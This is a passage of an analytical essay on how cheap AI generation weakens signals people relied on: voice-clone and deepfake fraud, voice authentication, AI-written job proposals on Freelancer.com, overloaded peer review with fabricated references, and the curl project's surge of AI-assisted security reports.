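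Müller and Choong (2026) provide a better comparison over time in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. They repeated a 2021 online listening game with many more players and 138 speech systems instead of 13.

| Experiment | Listeners | AI voices judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 2021 version | 472 | 27% | 73% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 version | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
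| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 49% | 56% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | 50 | 70% | 72% |

The closer the figures in the last two columns are, the less difference the listeners could hear. The 29% in the 2026 game is an average over old and new systems. Commercial services, which a scammer would be likely to use, fooled the players 39% of the time, the same rate as in Barrington's experiment a year earlier.

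The larger change in the game was that players had become more suspicious of real people. Part of this may have come from the clips, since the 2026 version took its real recordings from different collections. Suspicion also depends on what other clips people hear. Lavan's listeners judged 81% of the real recordings to be human when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. If the shift is real, though, cloning harms people who never meet a scammer, because someone who has had an accident and rings home from a stranger's phone is now harder to believe.

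*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) reports a much bleaker result, with 47 participants detecting fully synthetic speech at rates below chance. But the participants had to mark the suspicious parts of each clip, and the researchers scored each 0.2-second segment separately. Someone who noticed something wrong with a ten-second fake but flagged only one moment would have been marked wrong on most of the clip.

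"Indistinguishable" therefore describes Lavan's clones fairly but overstates the quality of many others. People can still hear some differences, but this is of little practical use. If one call in 1,000 came from a clone, someone with the accuracy Barrington measured who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would hang up on more than 500 real callers for every fake one. Practice helps little. Players of the online game improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment, 12 minutes of training made almost no difference to 30 Mandarin speakers. People on the phone also usually aren't listening for AI, so the 83% in Barrington's first experiment is probably closer to what a fraudster can expect.

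### Voices people know well

Nearly all these experiments used strangers' voices, but a fraudster imitates someone the victim knows. Familiarity seems to help a little. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's as about as trustworthy as real recordings or less so, whereas people who knew neither speaker tended to prefer the clones.

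A listener can notice that a friend's voice sounds slightly off without concluding that it is fake, because colds and bad phone lines have the same effect. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 papers on how well people detect fake voices, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one exception, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

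*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to testing a real scam. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call that used the cloned voice and appeared to come from that person's phone number. The calls were highly persuasive. Because the study had only 14 participants and no comparison call from an unknown number, it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the voice.

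### A payment approved on a video call

Companies relied on people recognising each other's voices and faces long before anyone considered this a procedure. In 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm sent almost a quarter of a million dollars to a scammer after a phone call. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice.

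Fraudsters have also faked video calls. Müller and Choong mention a $25 million fraud of this kind, which took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance worker received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected phishing. The fraudsters then invited the worker to a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues, all of them fakes. The call reassured the worker, who made the transfers and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

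The worker was right to distrust the message. Asking to see the person behind a payment would have been a sensible precaution a few years earlier, but here it failed. The company had not needed a written rule that a face on a screen proves identity, because until recently it practically did. The number of people on the call probably also made the fraud more convincing. If the impostors had been human, each extra colleague would have required another lookalike, who would also have been another accomplice who might talk. Software can add a face with little extra effort, so a meeting full of familiar people is hardly better evidence than a single familiar face.

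Prosecutors in New York now allege a larger scheme. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports their allegation that three men and their accomplices took about $129 million between 2024 and 2026 by imitating chief executives and lawyers from major firms on calls with employees. The men were arrested in Spain and Britain, and extradition requests are pending. If the allegations are true, a company can't rely on a lawyer to confirm what an executive said when both are voices on a call that somebody else set up. Calling back on a known number avoids this weakness.

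### Banks and job interviews

Some banks let customers authorise transfers by phone, and voice can serve as part of the identity check. When software does the checking, the control is deliberate, but it still relies on voices being hard to imitate, as a colleague does when recognising a caller by ear. The software typically turns a customer's speech into a list of numbers, stores it, and compares it with the speech on later calls. It has to allow for inexact matches, because a voice changes with age, illness and the quality of the line. A cloned voice can therefore pass if it is as close to the stored version as the customer's own voice would be during an illness or on a poor line.

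*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) disputes the idea that a voice is a unique imprint of its owner. Even a unique voice would make a poor password, because people give away samples whenever they post a video of themselves talking, and they cannot change their voice after someone has copied it.

Banks can add software that detects synthetic voices. The detector that Müller and Choong used was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than their human players. Its accuracy was only 84% on fakes from one of the newest families of speech systems, and detectors are generally less accurate on systems that weren't in their training data. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine calls, a bank that received 10,000 such calls a day would have to put 500 callers through another check. Banks can do this because they have other ways to identify people. It is unclear how much thieves have stolen by cloning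 customers' voices.

Remote hiring has a similar weakness. An employer who never meets a recruit assumes that the face in the interview belongs to the person named on the application, and that the same person will do the work. When candidates had to come to the office, employers could safely assume this without checking. The real-time video imitation that Lyu expected would let one person attend interviews using another person's face.

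Applicants can also be victims. AARP reports that Ron O'Brien, a 65-year-old communications executive, applied for a nonexistent $300,000-a-year job at a real company. A chatbot interviewed him by text, then a synthetic voice interviewed him by phone for half an hour. O'Brien realised he was talking to a bot but became suspicious only when the offer arrived within three days. Legitimate companies use automated systems too, so recognising the bot was not enough to tell him he was dealing with criminals.

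### How common family impersonation is

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a retired music teacher in Florida, answered the phone and heard what sounded like her daughter, sobbing that she had been in an accident. A man who said he was a police officer took over the call and demanded $15,000 for bail. Brightwell withdrew the cash and gave it to a courier. When the callers asked for another $30,000, her grandson checked a locator app and saw that Brightwell's daughter was at work.

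Cases like this get a lot of attention but make up a small part of reported fraud. AARP's helpline recorded about 700 family-impersonation scams in 2025, compared with 20,400 in which the scammer posed as a business or government agency.

Nobody knows what a clerk at the tax office sounds like, so a scammer who poses as one doesn't need to imitate anybody and can use the same script on millions of people. To impersonate a daughter, the scammer has to find a recording of her, work out who her mother is and get the mother's number, and that research is useful for only one family. AI can make the research easier, but while it takes any real effort, it limits how many families a scammer can target.

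Synthetic speech can still save labour for the larger group of scammers. According to Pindrop's head, the company's staff had listened in on a West African scam call centre for years when, in 2024, AI-generated voices replaced those of 12 employees they had come to recognise. This is separate from the loss of recognition as a safeguard, because the victims had never known the employees' voices.

The helpline's figures leave out victims who didn't report to it. This doesn't affect the ratio if victims of each kind of scam are equally reluctant to report. For family impersonation to be as common as the business and government scams, its victims would have to be 29 times less likely to report it. Some might stay quiet out of shame, and others may go only to the police, but a gap that large seems unlikely.

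Counting how many of the calls used AI is much harder. Researchers at Microsoft analysed 531,000 reports to AARP and the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, and found that scams victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold between 2023 and 2025. Some of that increase is probably real, but people have also heard far more about voice cloning since 2023, and victims who know it exists are more likely to suspect it.

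Brightwell is certain that she heard her daughter's voice, and believes that scammers copied it from a Facebook post. She may be right, but a person could also have faked the voice. A few sobbed sentences are easier for a human to fake than a calm conversation, and even in Barrington's experiment, the typical listener mistook two similar-sounding strangers for the same person on one trial in nine. Without a recording, nobody can find out afterwards whether the voice was an AI copy or a human imitation.

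The errors probably run in opposite directions for the two kinds of scam. A mother who learns that her daughter never called is likely to assume the voice was cloned, so reports of family impersonation may overstate the use of AI. Someone who spoke to a polite stranger from "the bank" may never suspect that the voice was synthetic, so reports of those scams may understate it. But even if all 700 family calls used a clone, they would be only about 3% of the impostor scams reported to the helpline.

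## Job applications that showed ability and interest

Employers used the effort put into a cover letter to judge which applicants could do the job and wanted it. The letter was a useful signal because writing about one vacancy usually took less time for someone who understood the work than for someone applying everywhere.

### Why an hour of writing was informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal separates two kinds of people if sending it is worthwhile for only one kind. His main example was education.

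Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 30 of them are strong candidates. A tailored letter takes a strong candidate one hour to write and anyone else four. It improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth two hours of work, so the strong candidates write one and the others send a generic letter. The employer can then identify the strong candidates just by noticing which letters are tailored.

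Now suppose software cuts the time to five minutes for everyone. All 100 applicants send a tailored letter, and the share of strong candidates among those who send one falls from 100% to 30%, the same as in the whole pool. An employer with time for ten interviews used to meet ten strong candidates and now meets three on average. Applicants can't easily stop writing tailored letters, because a generic one would now make them look unusually lazy.

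If the software had instead cut the two times to 6 and 24 minutes, everyone would have written a letter, but the employer could have sorted applicants as before by asking for something ten times as demanding. Asking for a longer letter doesn't help when the task takes everyone five minutes.

AI also saves the 30 strong candidates the 30 hours they used to spend on letters that had no other use. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives an example in which an employer can rank people by facts that are already visible and end up with exactly the same applicants as under a rule that demands effort from them, so all that effort was wasted. How much employers lose therefore depends on how much the letters added to what they could already see.

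### Applications on Freelancer.com

Two teams of economists have studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Anaïs Galdin, one of the economists, says employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them. On 19 April 2023, the site added a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

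In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. They measured tailoring by how many keywords a proposal shared with the job description, giving more weight to rare words. Before the launch, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored had a 17% higher chance of winning the job than others for the same job, after adjusting for price and reputation. The baseline chance was about one in 170.

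Cui and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to estimate the tool's effect on the workers who had it. This compares how outcomes changed for workers with and without access over the same months, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That was doubtful here, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, and the workers with access were much more active, so they may have adopted GPT-4 faster. Cui and colleagues assume that any such difference had settled within a month.

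Access to the AI tool raised the tailoring of proposals by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. The average is low because many workers rarely used the tool. In proposals written with it, tailoring rose by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the most generic proposals improved the most, which narrowed the gap in tailoring that employers had relied on. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by 5.2%, but this result doesn't hold under modest departures from the parallel-trends assumption.

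The effect on employers is clearer. After the launch, tailoring's relationship with callbacks weakened by 52%, and its relationship with job offers disappeared. These are before-and-after comparisons with no unaffected group of employers, and ChatGPT may account for part of the change. Tailoring lost 70% of its value in proposals written with the tool and 36% in the rest. Employers may sometimes have recognised the tool's style, but they also seem to have discounted tailoring in proposals that people wrote themselves. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers.

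Employers turned to work history instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished piece of work didn't noticeably change, and neither did wages. Five months is a short time, though, and few labour markets offer employers a public record of every applicant's past work. The site also limits workers' monthly applications, which may have spared employers some of the overload that other recipients of easily produced text face.

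### Whether the letters had said anything about the work

A callback shows what an employer believed about an applicant. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) also looked at how the jobs turned out, using data on 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs on the same site between January 2021 and July 2024.

A language model graded proposals on nine questions. Five were about how well the proposal was tailored to the job, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the description and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, correct English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions counted double, but a proposal scored zero on all five if it was almost identical to another by the same applicant, because reusing a template takes little effort. The site's click data also showed how long applicants took to apply after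 opening a job description.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Higher-scoring proposals had taken longer to write, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person. People who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This is Spence's mechanism on a tiny scale, since the average applicant spent only a minute and a half on a proposal.

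By 2024 the advantage of a better proposal had fallen from $26 to $15. Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. The score no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do well. The time an applicant spent on the proposal still did, but employers cannot see how long an applicant spent.

Tailoring scores on the site became more spread out, presumably because some people used AI and others didn't, whereas in the worked example all proposals became equally tailored. Employers could still distinguish a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference was no longer useful.

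In Cui's data, workers sent more than three-quarters of AI-written proposals within a minute of the click. A given worker's AI-written proposals won more jobs when the worker spent longer on them, but in Galdin and Silbert's data, extra time on an AI-written proposal was associated with a lower tailoring score. Employers may notice signs of care that the scores miss. People may also edit for longer when a job suits them, in which case the editing itself may have had no effect.

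### A simulated market without letters

Nobody can observe ability directly, so the observations so far don't show whether employers ended up hiring less able people. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT.

Each applicant in the model chooses a price and an amount of effort. Effort comes more easily to more able applicants, so they make more of it and send better proposals on average, though chance also plays a part. Employers then hire whoever seems to offer the best value. The economists know from the data how the odds of being hired varied with price and effort, and they assume that each applicant made the best choice given those odds. They can then use that choice to infer the applicant's ability and the lowest price the applicant would have accepted.

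Proposal quality had an estimated correlation of 0.55 with ability, while visible facts such as reputation and country explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. If these estimates are right, the employers in Cui's data who turned to reputation replaced a fairly good indicator of ability with a poor one. More able workers also tended to need slightly higher pay to take a job.

Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals and let workers compete on price alone. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because the more able workers were less willing to cut their prices. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time writing. Employers gained less than 1%, since lower wages made up for weaker workers. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1%.

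| | Observed after ChatGPT | Simulated with no written signal |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a better proposal (one standard deviation) | fell from $26 to $15 | none |
| Average winning price | down 5%, from $113 to $108 | down 5% |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire | down 3% | down 1.5% |
| Hiring of the ablest fifth | unknown | down 19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | unknown | up 14% |

The similar figures for prices and hiring only weakly support the model. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63 over the period, which could have lowered prices by itself, and AI changed coding work as well as the process of applying for it. Cui and colleagues found no fall in winning prices in the first five months.

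The simulation is also an extreme case because it removes the signal completely, whereas in 2024 a better proposal still had more than half its former value. The finding that hiring became less meritocratic depends on the assumption that effort reflects ability. A capable person who wrote proposals quickly because they were busy would count as less able in this model. The five-star ratings partly support this assumption, but they exist only for people who got the job.

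### Better letters, but no clear gain in interviews

Freelance proposals are short and for small jobs, but Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, tested longer letters for permanent jobs. In spring 2024 they gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write to one of four companies, including Philips and the bank Rabobank. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT after a ten-minute lesson in prompting. Two recruiters from the company then graded each application without knowing about the experiment.

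The letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, an only marginally significant difference, and the weakest letters improved the most. But the recruiters weren't significantly more likely to offer an interview. The introductions and closing paragraphs improved most, while the recruiters cared most about clarity and the section explaining why the applicant wanted the job. That section didn't improve significantly, even though students asked ChatGPT for help with it as often as with any other. ChatGPT also removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words, and the recruiters didn't rate the letters as any clearer.

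AI might still help applicants get interviews. The study had so few students that its result is also compatible with AI doubling the odds of a higher interview rating. The students used GPT-3.5, which was already outdated, and a current model that had read their CVs might write a much better paragraph about motivation.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five of these letters. Those who had to guess which ones involved ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told recruiters which letters involved ChatGPT, they didn't mark those letters down, but they did give higher marks to good letters that they knew a student had written alone. That preference was based on only four good letters, two written with ChatGPT and two without. Recruiters who didn't know ChatGPT had been used also preferred the two unaided letters, which may simply have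 been better.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues used the results to model a whole labour market and found that the loss from mismatched workers peaks at 0.8% of output, when about 80% of applicants use AI, and falls to zero when everyone does. That contradicts the worked example, in which universal use is the worst case. In their model, AI improves weak letters more than strong ones but never changes their order, so recruiters who know that everyone has used it can subtract the effect and recover the original ranking. In Spence's example, recruiters can't recover a ranking, because the letter was informative only through the effort it took. The data from Freelancer.com fit Spence better, since the scores stopped predicting how well people did the job. But a student's letter contains more personal detail than a freelancer's proposal, so AI may not remove the differences between letters to the same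 degree.

### Capable people who write poorly

Application letters reflected applicants' fluency in the employer's language and their free time, as well as their ability. If relying on letters excluded capable people who lacked fluency or time, those people could benefit from the loss of this signal.

Suppose 10 of the 30 strong candidates in the worked example write slowly, because they are working in a second language or are tired after a shift, and would also need four hours for a tailored letter. They don't send one, so all ten interviews go to the other 20 strong candidates. When AI lets everyone produce a tailored letter quickly, the employer can only pick at random. On average, the slow writers then get one interview between them instead of none, and the 20 fluent candidates get two instead of ten. The slow writers gain, but seven of the eight interviews the fluent candidates lose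 go to weak candidates, who can't do the job.

By contrast, a tool that only corrected language could cut the slow writers' time to one hour and leave the weak candidates' time at four, because the weak candidates would still have to work out what to say. All 30 strong candidates would then write a letter, and the employer would still meet only strong ones.

CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, reports on an experiment in which job seekers on an online labour market found work 8% more often when they had algorithmic help with their résumés. There was no evidence that employers were misled into hiring less qualified people. According to Abbas Nejad and colleagues, the experiment ran in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the software suggested corrections to text people had already written. Only a fifth of the job seekers came from English-speaking countries.

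There is some evidence that generative AI can have the same benefit. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments with employers and start-up investors. They found that judgements became 4 to 9% less accurate when the people writing to these evaluators had access to ChatGPT, but more accurate when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries. In their model, the outcome depends on whether AI improves experts' writing more or less than non-experts'. Experts with poor English have the most to gain, because help with the language lets evaluators see their expertise.

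The evidence from Freelancer.com is less favourable. Before ChatGPT, employers there paid for tailoring but put no significant value on the four general qualities, which included correct English. This suggests that poor English hadn't kept good programmers from being hired, at least among people whose English was good enough to use the site. AI mostly made it easy to tailor an application, which had been proof that the applicant had read the job description. We can't learn much about language from the Dutch experiment, because all the students were on courses taught in English.

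None of the studies tested whether applicants with little free time benefited. At a minute and a half per proposal and one success in about 170 applications, applicants spend roughly four hours on proposals for each job they win. A button that writes proposals would save most of that time, which would matter to someone with a second job or small children, but it would save every competitor the same amount.

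Newcomers may be worse off. On Freelancer.com, the share of applications from people who had never been hired on the site rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards. A good proposal used to be one of the few ways newcomers could stand out, but Cui and colleagues found employers giving more weight to work history, which newcomers don't have. Employers could instead set a short task or a test without AI, which *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests may restore the value of a signal. But a test takes up applicants' time, so it would again disadvantage people who have little to spare.

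## Papers, bug reports and code that took effort to produce

Scientific journals and free software projects can't easily stop reading once they find a good submission, as an employer with one vacancy can, because authors expect a judgement on every paper and any unread bug report might describe a serious security flaw. They could handle submissions from strangers because a plausible paper or report usually took much longer to produce than to check.

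### How cheap submissions use up checking time

Suppose a software project receives 100 reports of security flaws a month. Each takes an hour to check and 20 are valid, so the project spends five hours per valid report. If 400 reports arrive and still only 20 are valid, that rises to 20 hours.

The project can be in trouble even if the quality of reports doesn't fall. If 80 of the 400 reports are valid, checking still takes five hours per valid report, but the project needs 400 hours a month for it instead of 100. It also has four times as many flaws to repair. The last column of the table assumes that each repair takes five hours.

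| Reports a month | Valid | Hours of checking | Checking hours per valid report | Total hours with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 200 |
| 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 | 500 |
| 400 | 80 | 400 | 5 | 800 |

The extra reports create the most work when they are good, although users then get four times as many repairs. A project that gets too many bad reports needs a quicker way to recognise them. If the reports are good, it needs more people or must leave real flaws unrepaired for longer.

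The effort of writing a bug report used to limit how many a project received. If a report took ten hours to write and one hour to check, anyone who wanted to use up 100 hours of the project's time had to work for 1,000 hours. If AI cuts the writing to three minutes, one person can produce 160 reports in an eight-hour day, enough to keep a full-time checker busy for a month.

Ma (2026) makes a similar argument about science in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*. Peer review has always had to filter out unreliable papers, but there were fewer of them when writing a plausible one took expertise and time. When papers become easy to write but remain hard to check, peer review fails even if authors and reviewers are as conscientious as before. A field can keep up only while checking all its papers takes less time than its reviewers have.

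Reviewers spend much of their effort reconstructing a paper's argument. The author works out once how the claims, evidence and assumptions fit together, then explains this in prose. Every reviewer has to work it out again from the text before judging whether the evidence supports the claims.

Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem. People whose careers depend on how many papers they publish can keep using unreliable systems after reliable ones exist. Better AI also lets one author produce many more papers, each of which still needs to be checked. This second reason holds only while checking takes a lot of effort, since nearly effortless checks could keep up with any number of papers.

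### Submissions have outgrown reviewers

ICLR, one of the largest AI conferences, received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026, an increase of 68%. According to ICLR (2026), the number of reviewers grew by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674.

According to ICLR, about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who was qualified to help with the reviewing. The organisers rejected a quarter of these papers without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But some were excellent, so reviewers couldn't safely skip the whole group.

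The organisers say much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI could do a substantial part of the work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 studies and institutional records, includes Knight's estimate that ICLR submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterwards. But ChatGPT's success probably also drew people into the field, which would have raised submissions even if ChatGPT had written none of them.

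That explanation is less plausible for *Organization Science*, a management journal. Gartenberg and colleagues found that submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and that much of the increase came from manuscripts a commercial detector rated as heavily AI-assisted. The study covers only one journal, and the detector can be wrong.

It is harder to show that AI makes individual scientists more productive. Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review. They counted authors as adopting AI from the first paper that a detector flagged for AI use, and found that output was 36% to 60% higher afterwards, depending on the website. Renault and colleagues object that people whose output is already rising write more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. Their simulations produced similar increases even when AI had no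 effect on output.

A complete manuscript now proves little, because AI can produce one fully automatically. One system described in the survey produced 166 papers on AI topics, and reviewers had to read them to tell that most were weak. The 140 papers they assessed received an average score of 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 11.4% averaged six or more.

Some evidence also suggests that paper selection has become less accurate. Knight estimates that acceptance at ICLR now predicts a paper's later citations less well. Reviewers may have less time for each paper, and polished writing may no longer indicate careful work, much as tailored proposals stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com.

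### References that nobody looked up

Authors used to have to know that a paper existed before they could cite it. Language models can produce a convincing title and list of authors for a paper that nobody wrote. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references could not be matched even before ChatGPT, because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the study counted only the increase in unmatched references over that earlier rate.

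The four collections studied gained an estimated 147,000 non-existent references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In August the share of references that didn't exist ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a website for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Most affected papers had only a few such references among many real ones. This suggests that the non-existent references come mainly from ordinary authors who don't check what AI gives them, and much less from wholly fabricated papers.

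Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers and found that the share with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The two audits' totals differ widely. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, which Topaz's team also used. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz's audit left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. Zhao's estimate may count some real works as fabricated if authors now cite more works that the databases lack.

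Measurement errors can be larger than the problem being measured. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models were fabricated. After the researchers read the reference lists from the source files, they corrected the figure to about 0.14%.

Existing checks remove few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint website, get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints with such references later appeared in journals, 85% of the fabricated references remained.

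This is good evidence for Ma's view of how filters fail. The papers in Zhao's data have about 44 references each. If looking up a reference takes a minute, checking every reference in ICLR's 2026 submissions once would have taken about 14,000 hours. Reviewers could reasonably skip this check when inventing a reference saved an author little work. They seem to have kept skipping it after AI made fabrications common. The authors, however, changed their behavior by citing papers they had never looked up.

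References are also easy to check by machine. Zhao's software matched all but 1.54% of them in its main databases, which leaves less than one per paper for a person to look up. According to a retrospective from ICLR (2026), the organisers used a similar system on submissions. It often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with confirmed fabrications.

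### Reviewers who delegated the reading

Some reviewers apparently became less careful, though Ma's argument doesn't depend on this. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Russo Latona and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, estimate that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of ICLR's 2024 reviews. Papers that received an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't, and 4.9 points more likely if they were borderline.

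These figures depend on software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. When the organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, audited 969 submissions in 2026, a detector gave 28.2% of them its maximum AI score. Only 12.7% of the papers were high-confidence cases of AI writing when they ran the detector on 100-word passages. Detectors also sometimes classify a review as fully AI-generated when a person wrote it and used AI only to polish the wording.

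Overwork may have led reviewers to use AI, but the estimates don't test this. Either way, someone now has to check the reviews as well. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran two AI detectors on about 76,000 reviews. It asked area chairs, the researchers who supervise reviewers, to judge the quality of the reviews that both detectors flagged as entirely AI-written. The number of area chairs had nearly doubled in a year, from 823 to 1,634.

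### From invented flaws to too many real ones

The history of curl shows the difference between receiving bad submissions and receiving too many good ones. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A small group of volunteers and paid developers maintains it, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the security reports they receive.

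The project began paying rewards for valid reports through the website HackerOne in April 2019. During 2025 it received a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. Rewards make such reports worth sending even if they rarely earn one, because they take almost no effort to write.

Stenberg tried several ways to stop them, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The rewards ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

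By April the invented flaws had practically disappeared, but curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, slightly higher than in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. The curl project, the example at the start of this section, had moved from the second row of the table to the third.

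The end of the rewards probably discouraged some bad reports, but it can't explain why there were more good ones. Better AI tools seem a likelier cause, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. He had asked on social media, so people who had seen the trend may have been more likely to answer.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his time on these reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. For each valid report, he has to confirm the flaw, judge its importance, fix it, find out when it entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who found the flaw.

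Most of these flaws were already in curl before anyone reported them. Because finding them took skill and time, the maintainers had fewer reports to handle, but users kept running software that contained the flaws. More good reports therefore improve curl, provided somebody has time to deal with them.

In July the curl project stopped accepting security reports for a month. The maintainers went back to reviewing other people's code and working on features they had neglected. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, says the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency had come to light by the time it ended, but he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. None of the companies that use curl without paying for support signed a contract to get help during the pause.

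Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the pause. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first since 2023 that the project rated as high severity. An employee of the AI company Anthropic had found the high-severity one with the company's new scanning service, so curl would have left it unfixed if the project had ignored AI-assisted reports.

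Since 26 October the project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before a fix reaches users. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from autumn 2026, Stenberg says the maintainers were close to the limit of what they could handle. They had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

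### Why running a test is not enough

AI has made part of the maintainers' checking easier. A good security report includes a reproducer, a small program or set of instructions that triggers the flaw. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. A maintainer can run the reproducer and see whether it triggers the flaw in curl, however convincing or clumsy the written explanation is.

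A reproducer doesn't show whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. In November, Anthropic's service sent curl's maintainers reports of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, with reproducers and, in many cases, proposed fixes. The maintainers found a real problem in 41 of them but accepted only five as vulnerabilities. The other 36 were ordinary bugs, often in combinations of options that no real user is likely to choose. Of the other four reports, three described no bug at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

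The project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains the low figure. Still, people had to spend days judging all 45 reports. AI also adds to the work because reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, and people using similar tools send detailed duplicates of the same finding.

AI also helps the project review code that people submit. Automated reviewers comment on proposed changes before the maintainers accept them, and Stenberg says the accepted code would be worse without these reviews. He uses them in addition to human review.

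Tests also make code easier to produce. In autumn 2026 somebody used AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust, a programming language that prevents some common security mistakes. The rewrite reportedly cost $8,600 and took a little over three weeks. The agents could work from the existing code and thousands of tests, correcting the new version until it passed. A working program of 340,000 lines was once evidence that a team had spent years on it and would probably keep repairing it. It may no longer be evidence of either, so a company choosing software has to find out who will maintain it. During those three weeks, curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs that the copy still had.

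### From formal proofs to ordinary papers

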